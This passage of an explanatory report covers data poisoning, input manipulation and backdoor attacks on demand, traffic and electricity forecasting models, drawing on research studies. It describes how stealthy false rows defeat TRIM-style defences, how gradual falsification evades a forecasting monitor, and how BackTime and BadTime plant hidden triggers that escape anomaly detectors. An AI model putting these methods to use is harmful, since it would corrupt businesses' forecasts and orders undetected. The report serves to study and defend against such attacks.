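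TRIM's main practical weakness is that the company has to specify how many rows are false. If the guess is too low, false rows stay in the table, and if it is too high, TRIM removes good data. Müller and colleagues therefore developed iTrim, which runs TRIM with a series of guesses, measures the error on the remaining rows, and looks for the point where the error suddenly levels off. In the soup example, the mean squared error falls from about 4,800 to zero once TRIM drops the two false rows, and dropping more rows cannot improve it. With 2% of the warfarin rows false, iTrim brought the median error back down from 11.07 to 8.51.

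### False rows that look ordinary

Both defences depend on false rows having larger errors than true ones. Real sales vary, so an attacker can hide false rows among the variation.

Suppose the 50 true weeks consist of 25 with sales of 90 tins and 25 with sales of 110, always with one display. The best w is still 100. The attacker adds ten rows with one display and 90 tins, a figure that appears throughout the real records, which lowers w only to 98.3. If the company then runs TRIM and correctly tells it to discard ten rows, TRIM discards ten of the true rows of 110 and keeps all the false rows of 90, because the rows of 110 are now further from the forecast. The refitted w is 96.0, so the defence has more than doubled the damage. iTrim would not help much, because the error falls gradually as TRIM drops rows, without a sudden levelling off for iTrim to detect.

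The guarantee that Jagielski and colleagues proved for TRIM does not rule this out. With one false row for every five true ones, the best possible trimmed fit has a mean squared error of at most 1.25 times the clean level on some subset containing four-fifths of the true rows. In the example, TRIM easily meets this bound on the 40 true rows it kept, but the bound does not cover the ten it discarded.

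Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied this kind of attack systematically. Their attacker maximises:

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and gives more weight to stealth as α falls. The risk term is smallest when the false rows are about one typical error above or below the clean model's predictions, as the ten rows of 90 tins are.

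The group tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances. Stealthier rows did less damage to an undefended model, but they evaded TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, a defence that looks for rows with an unusual effect on training. At α = 0.1, the stealthiest setting, most of the defences left the model with a larger error than it had with no defence. The pattern was similar for neural networks. Even at α = 1, some defences helped only while the poisoned share was below about 15%.

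Other defences had mixed results. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) introduced Proda, which fits models to many random groups of rows, refits each one to the rows it predicts best and keeps the model with the lowest error. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested Proda, it usually worked well when a small share of the rows was poisoned and badly when a large share was, much like TRIM. Their own defence, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and uses that to set the range outside which it rejects rows, so the company doesn't have to guess how many rows are false. BayesClean beat most of the alternatives once more than 20% to 30% of the rows were false, but had no clear advantage below that. DUTI, which checks the training data against a small set of trusted records, also did well, except on the house-price data.

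Poisoning is harder to defend against when a table has many columns. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) found that robust regression could not withstand targeted attacks on such data, and demand tables often have a column for every promotion type, holiday and weather variable. Poisoning may be easier to detect if the attacker repeats a pattern. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) offers a test that looks for unusual patterns in the raw data before training, but its theory covers only attacks that add the same signal to many rows.

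Carnerero-Cano and colleagues shuffled their records to remove any drift, so their results may not carry over fully to sales histories, which contain trends and seasons. Drift probably helps the attacker, since a false change can pass for a new trend. In a supermarket example in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021), gradually lowering the recorded demand for three past weekends reduced the next order without setting off the model's monitor.

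### Changing one forecast

The attacks described so far make a model worse in general, but someone with a commercial motive is more likely to care about one product or place. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Manipulating Supply Chain Demand Forecasting With Targeted Poisoning Attacks*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Industrial Informatics*. According to the abstract, they considered linear regression models of demand and an attacker who controls the forecast for one specific target without spoiling the model's overall performance. In the related field of electricity forecasting, Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, developed an attack on a linear regression that predicts electricity demand.

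It is easy to see how a linear model allows this. Suppose the supermarket adds a column for cold weather:

weekly sales = w × number of displays + c × cold

Here "cold" is 1 in a cold week and 0 otherwise. The records contain 50 ordinary weeks with 100 tins sold in each and two cold weeks with 160 sold in each, all with one display. Fitting the model gives w = 100 and c = 60, so it forecasts 160 tins for a cold week.

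Now the attacker adds four rows marked as cold, each with one display and 100 tins. The forecast for a cold week becomes the average of the six cold rows, which is 120, while the forecast for an ordinary week stays at 100. The model's average error over the 52 true weeks is only 1.5 tins. A range check would not flag the added rows, because 100 is the most common sales figure in the table and only its combination with cold weather is false.

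TRIM would make this worse too. If the company sets it to discard four rows, it will almost always discard both true cold weeks, because they are now 40 tins from the forecast while the false ones are only 20 away. In the remaining rows, cold weather appears to have no effect on demand for soup, so the forecast for a cold week drops to 100 tins.

For a targeted attack, the share of false rows in the whole table matters less than their share among the rows that resemble the target. In a table covering 500 shops for 100 weeks, an attacker would have to falsify 2,000 rows to reach the 4% at which Flip doubled the error of most models. But if the model learns a separate cold-weather effect for each shop, four false rows could be enough to spoil one shop's forecast for cold weeks. Models that share one cold-weather effect across all shops are harder to poison this way, because hundreds of accurate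 cold-week rows would outweigh the four false ones.

### Boosted trees

Many retailers use gradient-boosted trees instead of linear models, and there is far less evidence about poisoning tree models. Gradient ascent does not work on a decision tree because the forecasts do not change smoothly with the training data. A small change to one row usually leaves the tree as it was, but the forecasts jump if the change is large enough to alter one of the tree's splits.

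An attacker can instead try changes one at a time, retrain the tree after each and keep the most damaging one. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) calculate in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* that choosing 500 rows to falsify out of 5,000 this way could require training 2.5 million trees. Their attack, Timber, is faster because it retrains only the branch of the tree that a change would affect. It did more damage than earlier attacks, ran faster, or both. The two defences they tested reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

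Timber doesn't transfer directly to demand forecasting. It changes yes-or-no labels, whereas demand records contain quantities. Calzavara and colleagues also applied it only to single trees and random forests, in which each tree learns independently. In a boosted model, each tree builds on the earlier ones, so changing one row can affect every later tree, and Timber's shortcut may save much less time.

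The soup example suggests how trees would respond to simpler attacks. A tree sorts rows into groups and, in the simplest case, forecasts each group's average. If the attacker adds the two rows with five displays and no sales, the tree can put them in their own group and still forecast 100 tins for a week with one display. LightGBM requires at least 20 rows per group by default, so it would keep all 52 rows together and forecast their average, 96.2. Both forecasts are far better than the linear model's 50, because an extreme input gives a row no extra influence in a tree.

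An extreme outcome can still distort a tree's forecasts. One false row with sales of 100,000 tins would raise the average of 50 true weeks from 100 to 2,059, so a company that uses trees still needs a range check on its sales figures. Trees would also offer little protection against the false cold weeks. If a tree has enough rows to put cold weeks in a separate group, it averages the true and false ones together, just as the linear model does. Flip also combines ordinary inputs with false outcomes, so it would probably work on boosted trees, but Müller and colleagues did not include trees among their seven models.

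## Changing an order through recent sales and outside feeds

An attacker who cannot influence training can still change an order by falsifying the figures a trained model uses to make its forecast. True rows in a training table dilute the effect of a false row, but not the effect of a false input such as last week's sales figure. Falsifying that figure can therefore be just as effective whether the supermarket trained the model on one year of records or ten. The effect is usually brief, but the supermarket may place an order before it ends.

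### Which past sales to falsify

Supermarkets often need forecasts for several weeks ahead. An autoregressive model can produce them recursively by forecasting next week's sales, then treating that forecast as a real sales figure when forecasting the week after. The autoregressive soup model, for example, adds 0.5 times last week's sales and 0.3 times sales from the week before that to a base of 20 tins.

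If true sales were 100 in both weeks and an attacker changes last week's figure to 140, the next three forecasts are 120, 122 and 117 instead of 100. The second is the furthest off because the false figure affects it both directly and through the first forecast. A supermarket that orders two weeks ahead would therefore over-order by slightly more than one that orders one week ahead.

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, showed how to calculate the best such change. (Despite the title, the model in their study is already trained, so this is input manipulation.) The attacker writes down the forecasts they would like to see, decides how much each date matters, and looks for the change to past values that minimises:

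weighted squared gap between forecasts and target + cost of making the change

The attacker can change the recorded values only within limits. In a linear model, the forecasts move in proportion to those values, so for many realistic limits, finding the attacker's best change is a standard quadratic problem that ordinary software solves exactly.

Some target forecasts are impossible to produce, and others require suspicious sales records. Suppose the attacker wants to leave next week's soup forecast at 100 tins and raise the following week's to 115. The only way to do this with two past figures is to record sales of 150 tins last week and 17 the week before, which anyone checking the records would probably question.

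Alfeld and colleagues describe several limits on an attacker. Someone who controls hijacked computers can add a limited number of false visits to a website each day but cannot remove real ones. A fuel trader with a store of gas can inflate past figures only up to a fixed total. A paper mill can raise its electricity use by running heaters or lower it by cutting production, but both cost it money.

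The test of the trader's case used US natural-gas prices from 2014 and a model that read the last five days and forecast the next ten. The attacker wanted the forecast to show price spikes of 0.15 on its fifth and tenth days and could raise the past prices by no more than 0.1 in total. The forecasts had both spikes and came very close to the best the model could produce for that target. A second attacker, who also could only raise past prices, wanted dips on the same days. This attacker largely got the later dip but had less success with the earlier one.

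Across 1,000 randomly generated models, the calculated attack clearly beat two simpler ones. One tried 100 random changes and kept the best, and the other adjusted one past value at a time. On the gas data, however, adjusting one value at a time worked nearly as well when the limit on each change was tight, so an attacker who can only make small changes may not need much mathematics.

These attackers knew the model and saw all the past values before choosing what to change. The soup model has only three unknown numbers, so a supplier who knew its form and saw a few forecasts and the sales behind them could usually work out the whole model. Someone who has to send each false figure before knowing the next true one couldn't carry out these attacks. Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, developed attacks that steer forecasts along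 a chosen path with as little manipulation as possible. If the attacker doesn't know the model, their method first estimates it from observations.

### Small errors in a weather feed

When a model uses many outside figures, an attacker can combine small changes to them into a large change in the forecast. Suppose a model forecasts soup sales using temperatures from ten places. Each extra degree raises the forecast by 2 tins for five of the places and lowers it by 2 tins for the other five. If every reading is one degree too high, the errors cancel. If each reading is off by one degree in a random direction, the forecast typically moves by about 6 tins. An attacker who picks the direction for each place can move it by 20. Accidental errors rarely all push the forecast the same way, so a company that has tested its model only with ordinary weather errors will underestimate the danger.

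Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, applied this idea to electricity demand in Switzerland. They trained three kinds of neural network on hourly demand, calendar data, and weather forecasts for several Swiss cities from an online service. The attacker could change only the temperatures, each by at most 4°F (about 2.2°C), and did not know the networks' parameters.

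One attack got around this lack of knowledge by working out the false temperatures on a substitute model. Another queried the real model with each temperature slightly raised and slightly lowered, to learn which change moved the forecast in the direction the attacker wanted. The attacks raised the average percentage error from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. Querying worked slightly better than the substitute for all three networks. Even when the attacker could change temperatures by no more than 1°F, some forecasts moved by more than 500 megawatts, when demand normally lay between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts.

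The group then fed the false forecasts into a simulated power system with seven generators. When the attacker pushed the forecasts down, the operator scheduled too few generators for the next day. Over ten simulated weeks, the operator had to cut off some customers on 27% of days with the substitute method and 31% with the querying method.

These results probably overstate the danger to a supermarket. Demand for most groceries depends less on temperature than demand for electricity does. The substitute model was also trained on the same data as the real one, and few outsiders would have that data. The attacker had to control the temperature data for several cities over many hours, so heating the sensor at one weather station with a hairdryer would not be enough. Someone with access to the weather company's systems, or to the supermarket's connection to them, could do it.

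Attackers can also choose when to change the data. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked a neural network that forecast household electricity use minute by minute. Their method calculates a range around each forecast and changes the data only when that range is unusually wide compared with recent ones, which happened in fewer than 10% of time steps. On the steps it attacked, the error was up to 2.42 times as large as under an earlier attack that did not select time steps. A detector also had more trouble telling attacked data from clean data.

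The figure of 2.42 compares one attack with another, not an attacked forecast with a clean one. The method attacks when the range is wide. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe these as times when the model is confident, but a wide range normally means that it is uncertain. Errors at such times would tend to be larger even without an attack, so part of the advantage may come from choosing minutes that were already hard to forecast. The attacker also had full knowledge of the model. Still, timing is likely to matter in retail, where a false forecast just before Christmas costs far more than the same error in a quiet week in February.

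### What a wrong forecast costs

The harm from a false forecast depends on the ordering rule that turns it into a purchase. For goods a shop orders once per selling period, the standard rule weighs the cost of running out against the cost of leftover stock. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

Suppose the supermarket sells fresh soup for 10 a pot, pays 6 for it and can sell leftovers for 4. Each pot too few loses a profit of 4, and each pot too many loses 2. The best order is the quantity that has the following chance of covering demand:

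(price − cost) ÷ (price − resale value) = 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67

*Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) calls this the critical fractile. If demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best order is 100 + 0.43 × 20, or about 109 pots. Even this order usually differs from actual demand, and the expected cost of ordering too many or too few is 43.6.

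The next table shows what happens if an attacker shifts the forecast mean and leaves the standard deviation alone.

| Forecast | Order | Expected cost of over- and under-ordering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 109 | 43.6 |
| 5% too low | 104 | 45.0 |
| 15% too low | 94 | 56.7 |
| 30% too low | 79 | 94.3 |
| 15% too high | 124 | 54.2 |

A forecast that is 5% too low adds almost nothing to the expected cost, because the order already balances the cost of ordering too much against the cost of ordering too little. A forecast that is 15% too low raises the expected cost by 30%, though expected profit falls by only about 4%, from 356 to 343. Doubling the error to 30% nearly quadruples the added cost. An attacker who must keep each change small to avoid notice will therefore do little damage to any single product of this kind, unless the damage spreads or lasts.

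Cutting one order can also lower later forecasts if the company doesn't correct its sales records for the demand it missed when shelves were empty. Cutting the order from 109 pots to 94 lowers average sales from 95.6 to 88.4, and the next forecast starts from the lower figure. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) analyses how to set orders using sales records that leave out unmet demand.

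### A false decline that the monitor accepted

*Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, by the statistician Roi Naveiro, is one of the few studies to trace the effect of falsified sales through to an order. Its attacker looks for records that will make a supermarket buy less and cares about the forecast only as a means to that.

The supermarket forecasts daily sales of one product with a model that has a trend and a weekly pattern. The model updates after each day's sales, so false records act both as inputs and as training data. On day 70 the supermarket decides how much to stock for Friday to Sunday of the following week, using an ordering rule like the one for fresh soup. With accurate records, it orders 136 units. The attacker can falsify sales records for the three weeks before the decision and wants an order of no more than 116, a cut of about 15%.

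A monitor stands in the way. Each day it calculates:

ratio = probability the model gave to today's sales ÷ probability an alternative model gave

A ratio well below 1 means that the sales were unlikely under the model. The monitor also multiplies the ratios over recent runs of days and raises an alarm if any product falls below a threshold. Suppose the ratio is 0.7 on five days in a row. No single day looks alarming, but the product is about 0.17, which would raise an alarm if the threshold were 0.2. Small changes in the same direction can therefore raise an alarm even if each would pass a check on its own.

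Naveiro compared two ways of hiding the attack. The first used the smallest total change to the records that would bring the order down to 116, but it set off the monitor. The second used the change that kept the monitor's lowest score as high as possible. In the solution found by computer search, the attacker lowered the recorded sales gradually over the previous three weekends, so the model had time to adapt and each new figure looked like a continuation of the last. The order again fell to 116, but the monitor's scores stayed close to those for the true records.

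He also tried the method on an advertising company that forecasts visits to a web page. The company should buy an advert only if it expects more than about 105 visits, and the true forecast was about 80. The attacker could only add visits, as someone with a program that opens web pages could. By adding a few false visits in each of the last 20 periods before the decision, the attacker raised the forecast above that threshold without triggering an alarm.

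In both cases the attacker knew the model, the monitor, the true data and the costs behind the decision. Naveiro suggests an insider as an example. The attacker also planned the whole change at once with the true figures already known, whereas someone falsifying sales day by day would have to guess what customers would buy next. The supermarket test covers one product and one decision, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work. A less informed attacker might still copy the general approach, since a slow decline is an obvious thing to try.

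### How one false order grows upstream

A false forecast leads a company to send false orders to its suppliers. Suppliers often react to a change in orders by changing their own orders even more, which is called the bullwhip effect.

A common ordering rule shows why. Under an order-up-to rule, a company sets a target for its stock, including goods on the way, and each week orders enough to get back to the target. The target is the one-week forecast multiplied by the lead time (the number of weeks of demand the stock must cover), plus a fixed reserve. Suppose a wholesaler has a two-week lead time and forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last four weeks' orders. Its customer, the supermarket, normally orders 100 tins of soup a week, but a false forecast makes it order 116 once.

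The wholesaler has to replace the 116 tins. Its four-week average has also risen by 4, which raises its target by 8, so it orders 124. Four weeks later the false order drops out of the average, the target falls by 8 again, and the wholesaler orders only 92. For a lead time of L weeks and an average over p weeks, the rule is:

order = newest demand + (L ÷ p) × (newest demand − demand p weeks earlier)

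An unexpected extra order therefore grows by a factor of 1 + L/p at each company and then partly reverses. Here the factor is 1.5. If the soup maker and the company that makes its cans follow the same rule, with quantities measured in tins of soup, the orders are:

| Company placing the order | Week 0 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supermarket | 116 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
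| Wholesaler | 124 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Soup maker | 136 | 76 | 104 | 100 |
| Can maker | 154 | 46 | 118 | 98 |

Orders in the weeks between are all 100. The extra 16 tins have become 54 by the time the can maker orders its steel, and a month later it orders less than half the usual amount. The can maker has never dealt with the supermarket and would struggle to trace the cause.

The growth depends on how quickly companies react. If the wholesaler averaged its orders over 52 weeks instead of four, it would turn the extra 16 tins into only 16.6, but it would also respond more slowly to real changes in demand. Petropoulos and colleagues report that order-up-to rules with moving averages amplify every pattern of demand, whatever the lead time. In their example of a British dairy product, the variance of production orders was 7.68 times that of the retailer's demand, so the swings were nearly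 three times as large.

Simulations can produce far larger figures. *Deepbullwhip* (2026), a program for studying the bullwhip effect, found a total amplification of 427 times in a simulated semiconductor supply chain with four tiers. But the severity in artificial and real data differed by a factor of 155, so the 427 figure is a poor guide for a real chip maker.

Companies can reduce the growth by sharing the retailer's demand figures with everyone upstream. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the effect then increases linearly from tier to tier instead of multiplying. In the soup example, the extra orders would be 24, 32 and 40 tins instead of 24, 36 and 54. But sharing weakens security, because every company in the chain then uses the supermarket's figures directly, and none has an independent series to check them against if they are false.

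### When the direction of an error matters more than its size

For a single order, a larger forecasting error in a given direction always costs more, but that isn't true of every decision. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied factories that save money by using most of their electricity in hours when they expect it to be cheap. The researchers falsified the wind, solar, demand and past-price data that a neural network used to forecast German electricity prices.

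One attack was designed to make the price forecast as wrong as possible, and it tended to shift the whole day's prices up or down. The other, called the mirror attack, was designed to turn the day's pattern upside down, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack changed the forecasts two to three times as much, but the mirror attack cost the factories more.

Suppose electricity will cost 55 in the morning and 65 in the afternoon. A false forecast of 25 and 35 is wrong by 30 in both periods, but the factory still runs in the morning and loses nothing. If the false forecast is instead 65 and 55, it is wrong by only 10 in each period, but the factory runs in the afternoon, when electricity costs more.

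Losses were small when the attacker changed each input by no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation, which Kortmann and Cramer thought a person might overlook. The four industrial processes they modelled then kept more than 90% of their savings, even though the attacker knew the forecasting network exactly. For a plant that makes hydrogen from water, the mirror attack added €40,900 to November's electricity bill, compared with normal savings of €896,000. Changes five times as large added €785,500 but would be easy to see. In summer, even the largest attack failed to wipe out the savings, because abundant solar power gave prices a strong daily pattern.

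The same reasoning probably applies to logistics. If a retailer has 1,000 pots of soup to divide between its shops in proportion to forecast demand, a forecast that is 15% too low everywhere leaves every shop's share unchanged. A smaller error that swaps the forecasts for two towns sends too much soup to one and too little to the other. A company that monitors only its average forecasting error would consider the first case worse.

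### Arrival times and routes

Routing decisions also depend on comparisons between roads. Adding ten false minutes to one road can send every lorry down another, while adding them to every road to a warehouse makes the arrival estimate wrong without changing the route.

Researchers have tested attacks on the traffic forecasts behind such estimates. Many of these forecasts come from graph neural networks, which model how roads connect, so a jam on one road affects the forecasts for its neighbours. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* (2021), Google Maps has used this type of network to improve its arrival times. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) describes a gray-box attack on a network that predicts road speeds in the San Francisco Bay Area. The attack raised the average error from 0.95 to 3.95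 miles per hour for forecasts five minutes ahead, and from 1.98 to 6.13 for forecasts an hour ahead.

A lorry driver might barely notice a quadrupled error in the speed forecast. If the true speed is 60 miles per hour and the forecast is 6 too low along the entire route, a one-hour journey appears to take about 67 minutes. That could matter for a tight delivery slot or a choice between two similar roads, but it would not disrupt a warehouse that allows half an hour for delays.

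Other studies assume that the attacker can change travel-time data directly. In *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026), the attacker uses a public map to pick the road links that look busiest, then makes routes through them appear faster than they are. Suppose one route takes 50 minutes and another takes 40. If the attacker takes 30% off the first route's displayed time, it appears to take 35 minutes, and a driver who trusts the display loses 10 minutes. The study treats this as an extreme case because the attacker faces no defences and does not try to hide.

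*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) models an attacker who also risks being detected. The attacker knows every vehicle's location and destination and tries to maximise the total travel time of all vehicles. A sudden jam on one isolated road would look suspicious, so a careful attacker has to imitate how real congestion spreads to nearby roads. This makes the attack harder to detect but requires more false data.

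*Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) describes an experiment that changed the routes recommended by the navigation service Waze. Researchers created a large number of simulated drivers, built up their reputations and had them report false positions, which produced fake traffic jams. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, the later Waze experiment with simulated phones, also tested whether false reports spread to Google Maps. Fake accidents and roadworks appeared there without any check, but fake congestion did not. A delivery company that compares two traffic services could therefore still see the same false accident in both.

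Researchers who study attacks on models have given less attention to ship arrivals, although false ship positions are common. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) found 17,936 episodes of abnormal positions, involving 2,663 ships, in data from late November 2024 to early February 2025. A smooth false drift is harder to notice than a sudden jump onto an airport, which is easy to exclude, and it can change an estimated arrival time by hours. For example, a ship 480 nautical miles from port and travelling at 16 knots will arrive in 30 hours. A false position 48 miles closer cuts the estimate to 27 hours, and the port may call in a crane crew three hours early.

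False arrival times can also change orders. Some companies estimate lead times from recent deliveries, and Petropoulos and colleagues warn that this can greatly increase the bullwhip effect. Suppose false positions lead the wholesaler to estimate that its soup now takes three weeks to arrive instead of two. Its stock target rises by a week's demand, so it orders 200 tins instead of 100, although nobody has touched its sales data. When the estimate returns to two weeks, the target falls by 100 and the wholesaler orders nothing.

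## Hidden triggers in neural forecasting models

A model with a backdoor forecasts normally, possibly for months, until someone writes the trigger into its recent data, so the attacker can choose when to distort the forecasts. Ordinary poisoned training rows, by contrast, start to distort forecasts as soon as the company retrains its model, and a falsified input distorts the next forecast. Researchers have planted backdoors in neural networks that forecast traffic, weather and electricity, but few people are likely to have as much access to a retailer's records as the attacker had in those experiments.

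### Why a backdoor is harder to plant in a forecast

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small mark to some of the training images and changing their labels. Forecasting data has no separate labels because the model learns to predict the next stretch of the same series. The attacker therefore has to insert the trigger into the series and put false values immediately after it.

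In *BackTime*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented the first attack to plant a backdoor in a model that forecasts several series together. Unlike someone altering a photograph, who can see the whole image first, an attacker setting off a backdoor in a live forecast has to write each value before the next true one exists. The researchers point out that the trigger therefore has to depend only on past values.

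The training program cuts the record into overlapping windows, each starting one step after the last and made up of a stretch of history and the stretch that followed. Suppose a window has twelve steps of history and twelve of future, and the attacker writes a trigger of four steps followed by a target pattern of seven. Thirty-four windows then contain at least one false value. In seven of them, the history contains the whole trigger and the future contains at least part of the target pattern, but only one of the seven contains the whole pattern in its future. Most of the other windows contain fragments, such as a target pattern with no trigger before it, and the model learns little about the connection from them. When BackTime designs its triggers, it counts only windows whose history contains the whole trigger, and gives them less weight as less of the target pattern remains in the future.

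### How BackTime works

Many of the tests used PEMS03, a set of traffic counts that 358 road sensors in California recorded every five minutes. The forecasting model uses the last hour of counts from all the sensors to predict the next hour. A channel is one of the series that a model forecasts together, in this case the counts from one sensor. In a retailer's model, a channel might be the sales of one product. The attacker falsifies 30% of the channels and inserts a trigger at 3% of the time steps. The trigger lasts 20 minutes, and the target pattern that follows it lasts 35 minutes.

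The BackTime attack first looks for time steps when a forecasting model is easy to mislead. Lin and colleagues trained a model on clean data, sorted the time steps into ten groups by the size of the model's error, and planted the same simple backdoor in each group in turn. The backdoor worked best in the groups where the clean model's errors were largest. The attack therefore trains a stand-in model and picks the 3% of time steps with the largest errors. In a sales history, these would probably be promotions and periods of unusual weather, when people already expect odd figures.

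A second neural network then generates the trigger. Its inputs are the six time steps before the trigger and a map of which channels tend to move together, since a trigger that works on one road often works on a similar one. Without constraints, this generator learned to produce large triggers, which a forecasting model learns quickly but a detector might also notice. The researchers therefore limited each trigger value to 0.2 standard deviations of the data. They also penalised triggers whose values did not add up to roughly zero, so that a trigger fluctuates like ordinary noise.

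Next, BackTime rewrites the data by adding each of the trigger's four values to the last true value before the trigger. If a road carried 200 cars at that point and the trigger is −5, +5, −5, +5, the record shows 195, 205, 195 and 205. The next seven counts become 200 plus the target pattern, which can move them up to 0.4 standard deviations from 200. In the main tests, the target pattern was a cone, which rises and then falls back.

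Finally, the attack trains the two networks in turn to improve the trigger. It trains the stand-in model for a round on the poisoned data, then holds that model fixed while it adjusts the generator to bring the forecasts closer to the target pattern. It rewrites the data with the new triggers and repeats. This is the same nested problem as in linear regression, but BackTime solves it only approximately because retraining a neural network from scratch after every small change would take far too long. The attacker then hands over the data and plays no part in the real training, in which the victim may use a different kind of network.

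An attack that alters the data at 3% of the time steps can make up to 33% of the record in the affected channels false, or about a tenth of all the numbers in the dataset, because each chosen step leads to eleven false values. The share is lower if the chosen steps are close together, because the false stretches overlap.

### What the attack achieved

Lin and colleagues measured the mean absolute error in two ways. On clean inputs, they compared the forecast with what happened, and the attacker needs this error to stay low so that nobody suspects a backdoor. On inputs containing the trigger, they compared the forecast with the attacker's target pattern, so a low error means the attack works. The table gives averages over three kinds of neural network. For models without a backdoor, the second error shows how far their normal forecasts are from the target pattern.

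| Data | Clean error, no backdoor | Clean error, BackTime | Distance from target, no backdoor | Distance from target, random trigger | Distance from target, BackTime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
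| Electricity transformers (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

On PEMS03, the backdoored models followed the target pattern about as closely as they normally predict real traffic. Their error on clean data rose by about 6%, which a company could easily attribute to chance. On three of the other datasets, the poisoned models were more accurate than the clean ones. Poisoning is unlikely to have helped them, so the clean results probably vary a lot between training runs.

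A random trigger achieved much of the same effect as BackTime, though it uses one fixed set of random values everywhere, with no generator and no stand-in model. With a network called FEDformer on PEMS04, it brought forecasts to within 16.67 of the target, compared with 25.92 for BackTime, even though BackTime had used FEDformer as the stand-in to design its triggers. With another network, TimesNet, on PEMS03, BackTime had an effect and the random trigger had none. Careful design seems mainly to make the attack work on more kinds of network, and a crude attack might still succeed by luck.

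Lin and colleagues also ran two anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD, on the poisoned records. Both are neural networks that learn what clean data looks like and give high scores to time steps that depart from it. The usual measure of success is AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned time step higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across the five datasets, USAD's AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.54 and GDN's from 0.53 to 0.65.

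BackTime was easier to detect in a later test. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival attack, reports detection AUCs of 0.60 to 0.80 for BackTime on three electricity datasets. Even GDN, the detector that scored 0.80, would not have been much use to a company. When the researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of clean time points, it caught only about 6% of poisoned ones.

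### Longer forecasts and delayed effects

BackTime controls a twelve-step forecast, whereas retailers plan promotions and supplier terms weeks or months ahead. A small change in recent values has little influence on forecasts that far ahead. Xiang and colleagues designed their attack, BadTime, for forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, which is up to 30 days with hourly data.

BadTime places parts of the trigger in the channels that most influence the target forecast and calculates the best delay for each. For example, if temperature affects electricity demand several hours later, BadTime inserts false temperatures several hours before the target period. The trigger looks fairly ordinary because the attack creates it by adjusting a copy of real data that preceded a pattern similar to the target.

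BadTime also mixes poisoned windows whose true future already resembled the target pattern with ones whose true future looked very different. If all the windows were of one kind, the model could learn to associate the target pattern with whatever else those windows had in common instead of with the trigger.

Across seven datasets and six kinds of network, the average distance from the target pattern was 0.288 for BadTime and 0.673 for BackTime. These figures are on a different scale from those in the table. BadTime's error on clean data was 0.7% higher than without a backdoor. At 720 steps on one dataset, the distance was 0.505 for BadTime, 0.857 for BackTime and 0.960 for a clean model, so BackTime had little effect at that range and BadTime closed about half the gap to the target.

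The comparison is uneven, however, because BackTime's attacker only supplies data, whereas BadTime assumes that the attacker runs an outside firm to which the victim sends its data for training. BadTime is therefore partly a case of model tampering. Its attacker gives the few poisoned windows extra weight during training. With a standard training objective, the distance on one dataset rose from 0.312 to 0.561, compared with 0.781 for a clean model, so the attack lost about half its effect. A company that hires an outside forecasting firm, as the snack manufacturer did, has to trust the firm not to tamper with the training in this way.

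The victim can remove most of the backdoor by training the finished model further on clean data, but this takes a lot of data. Further training on 5% of the original training data removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor's effect on three datasets, while training on half of that data removed 86% to 95%. A company that can train on that much data has little reason to pay someone else to train its model.

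*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of BackTime, that the false forecast begins at the next step. A false forecast for tomorrow may come too late to change tomorrow's stock. The new attack gives the trigger generator the point in the forecast where the target pattern should begin, and this point can differ between channels. In the paper's example, the forecast shows congestion on the detours before the main road, which leaves drivers without an alternative route.

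Removing the information about position increased the distance from the target pattern from 16.9 to 30.6 in one test. The complete attack came closer to the target than BackTime on four of the five datasets. On PEMS03, for instance, its distance was 17.2, compared with 22.0 for BackTime and 18.6 for a much simpler method that uses real stretches of data as triggers. But Liu and colleagues had trained BackTime to use the same delay for every channel and then tested it with a different delay for each. The delays were also short. The researchers describe an attacker who wants an effect two and a half hours later, but they tested twelve-step forecasts with a seven-step pattern, so the pattern could begin at most five steps late, or 25 minutes on the traffic data.

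### Choosing the error that costs most

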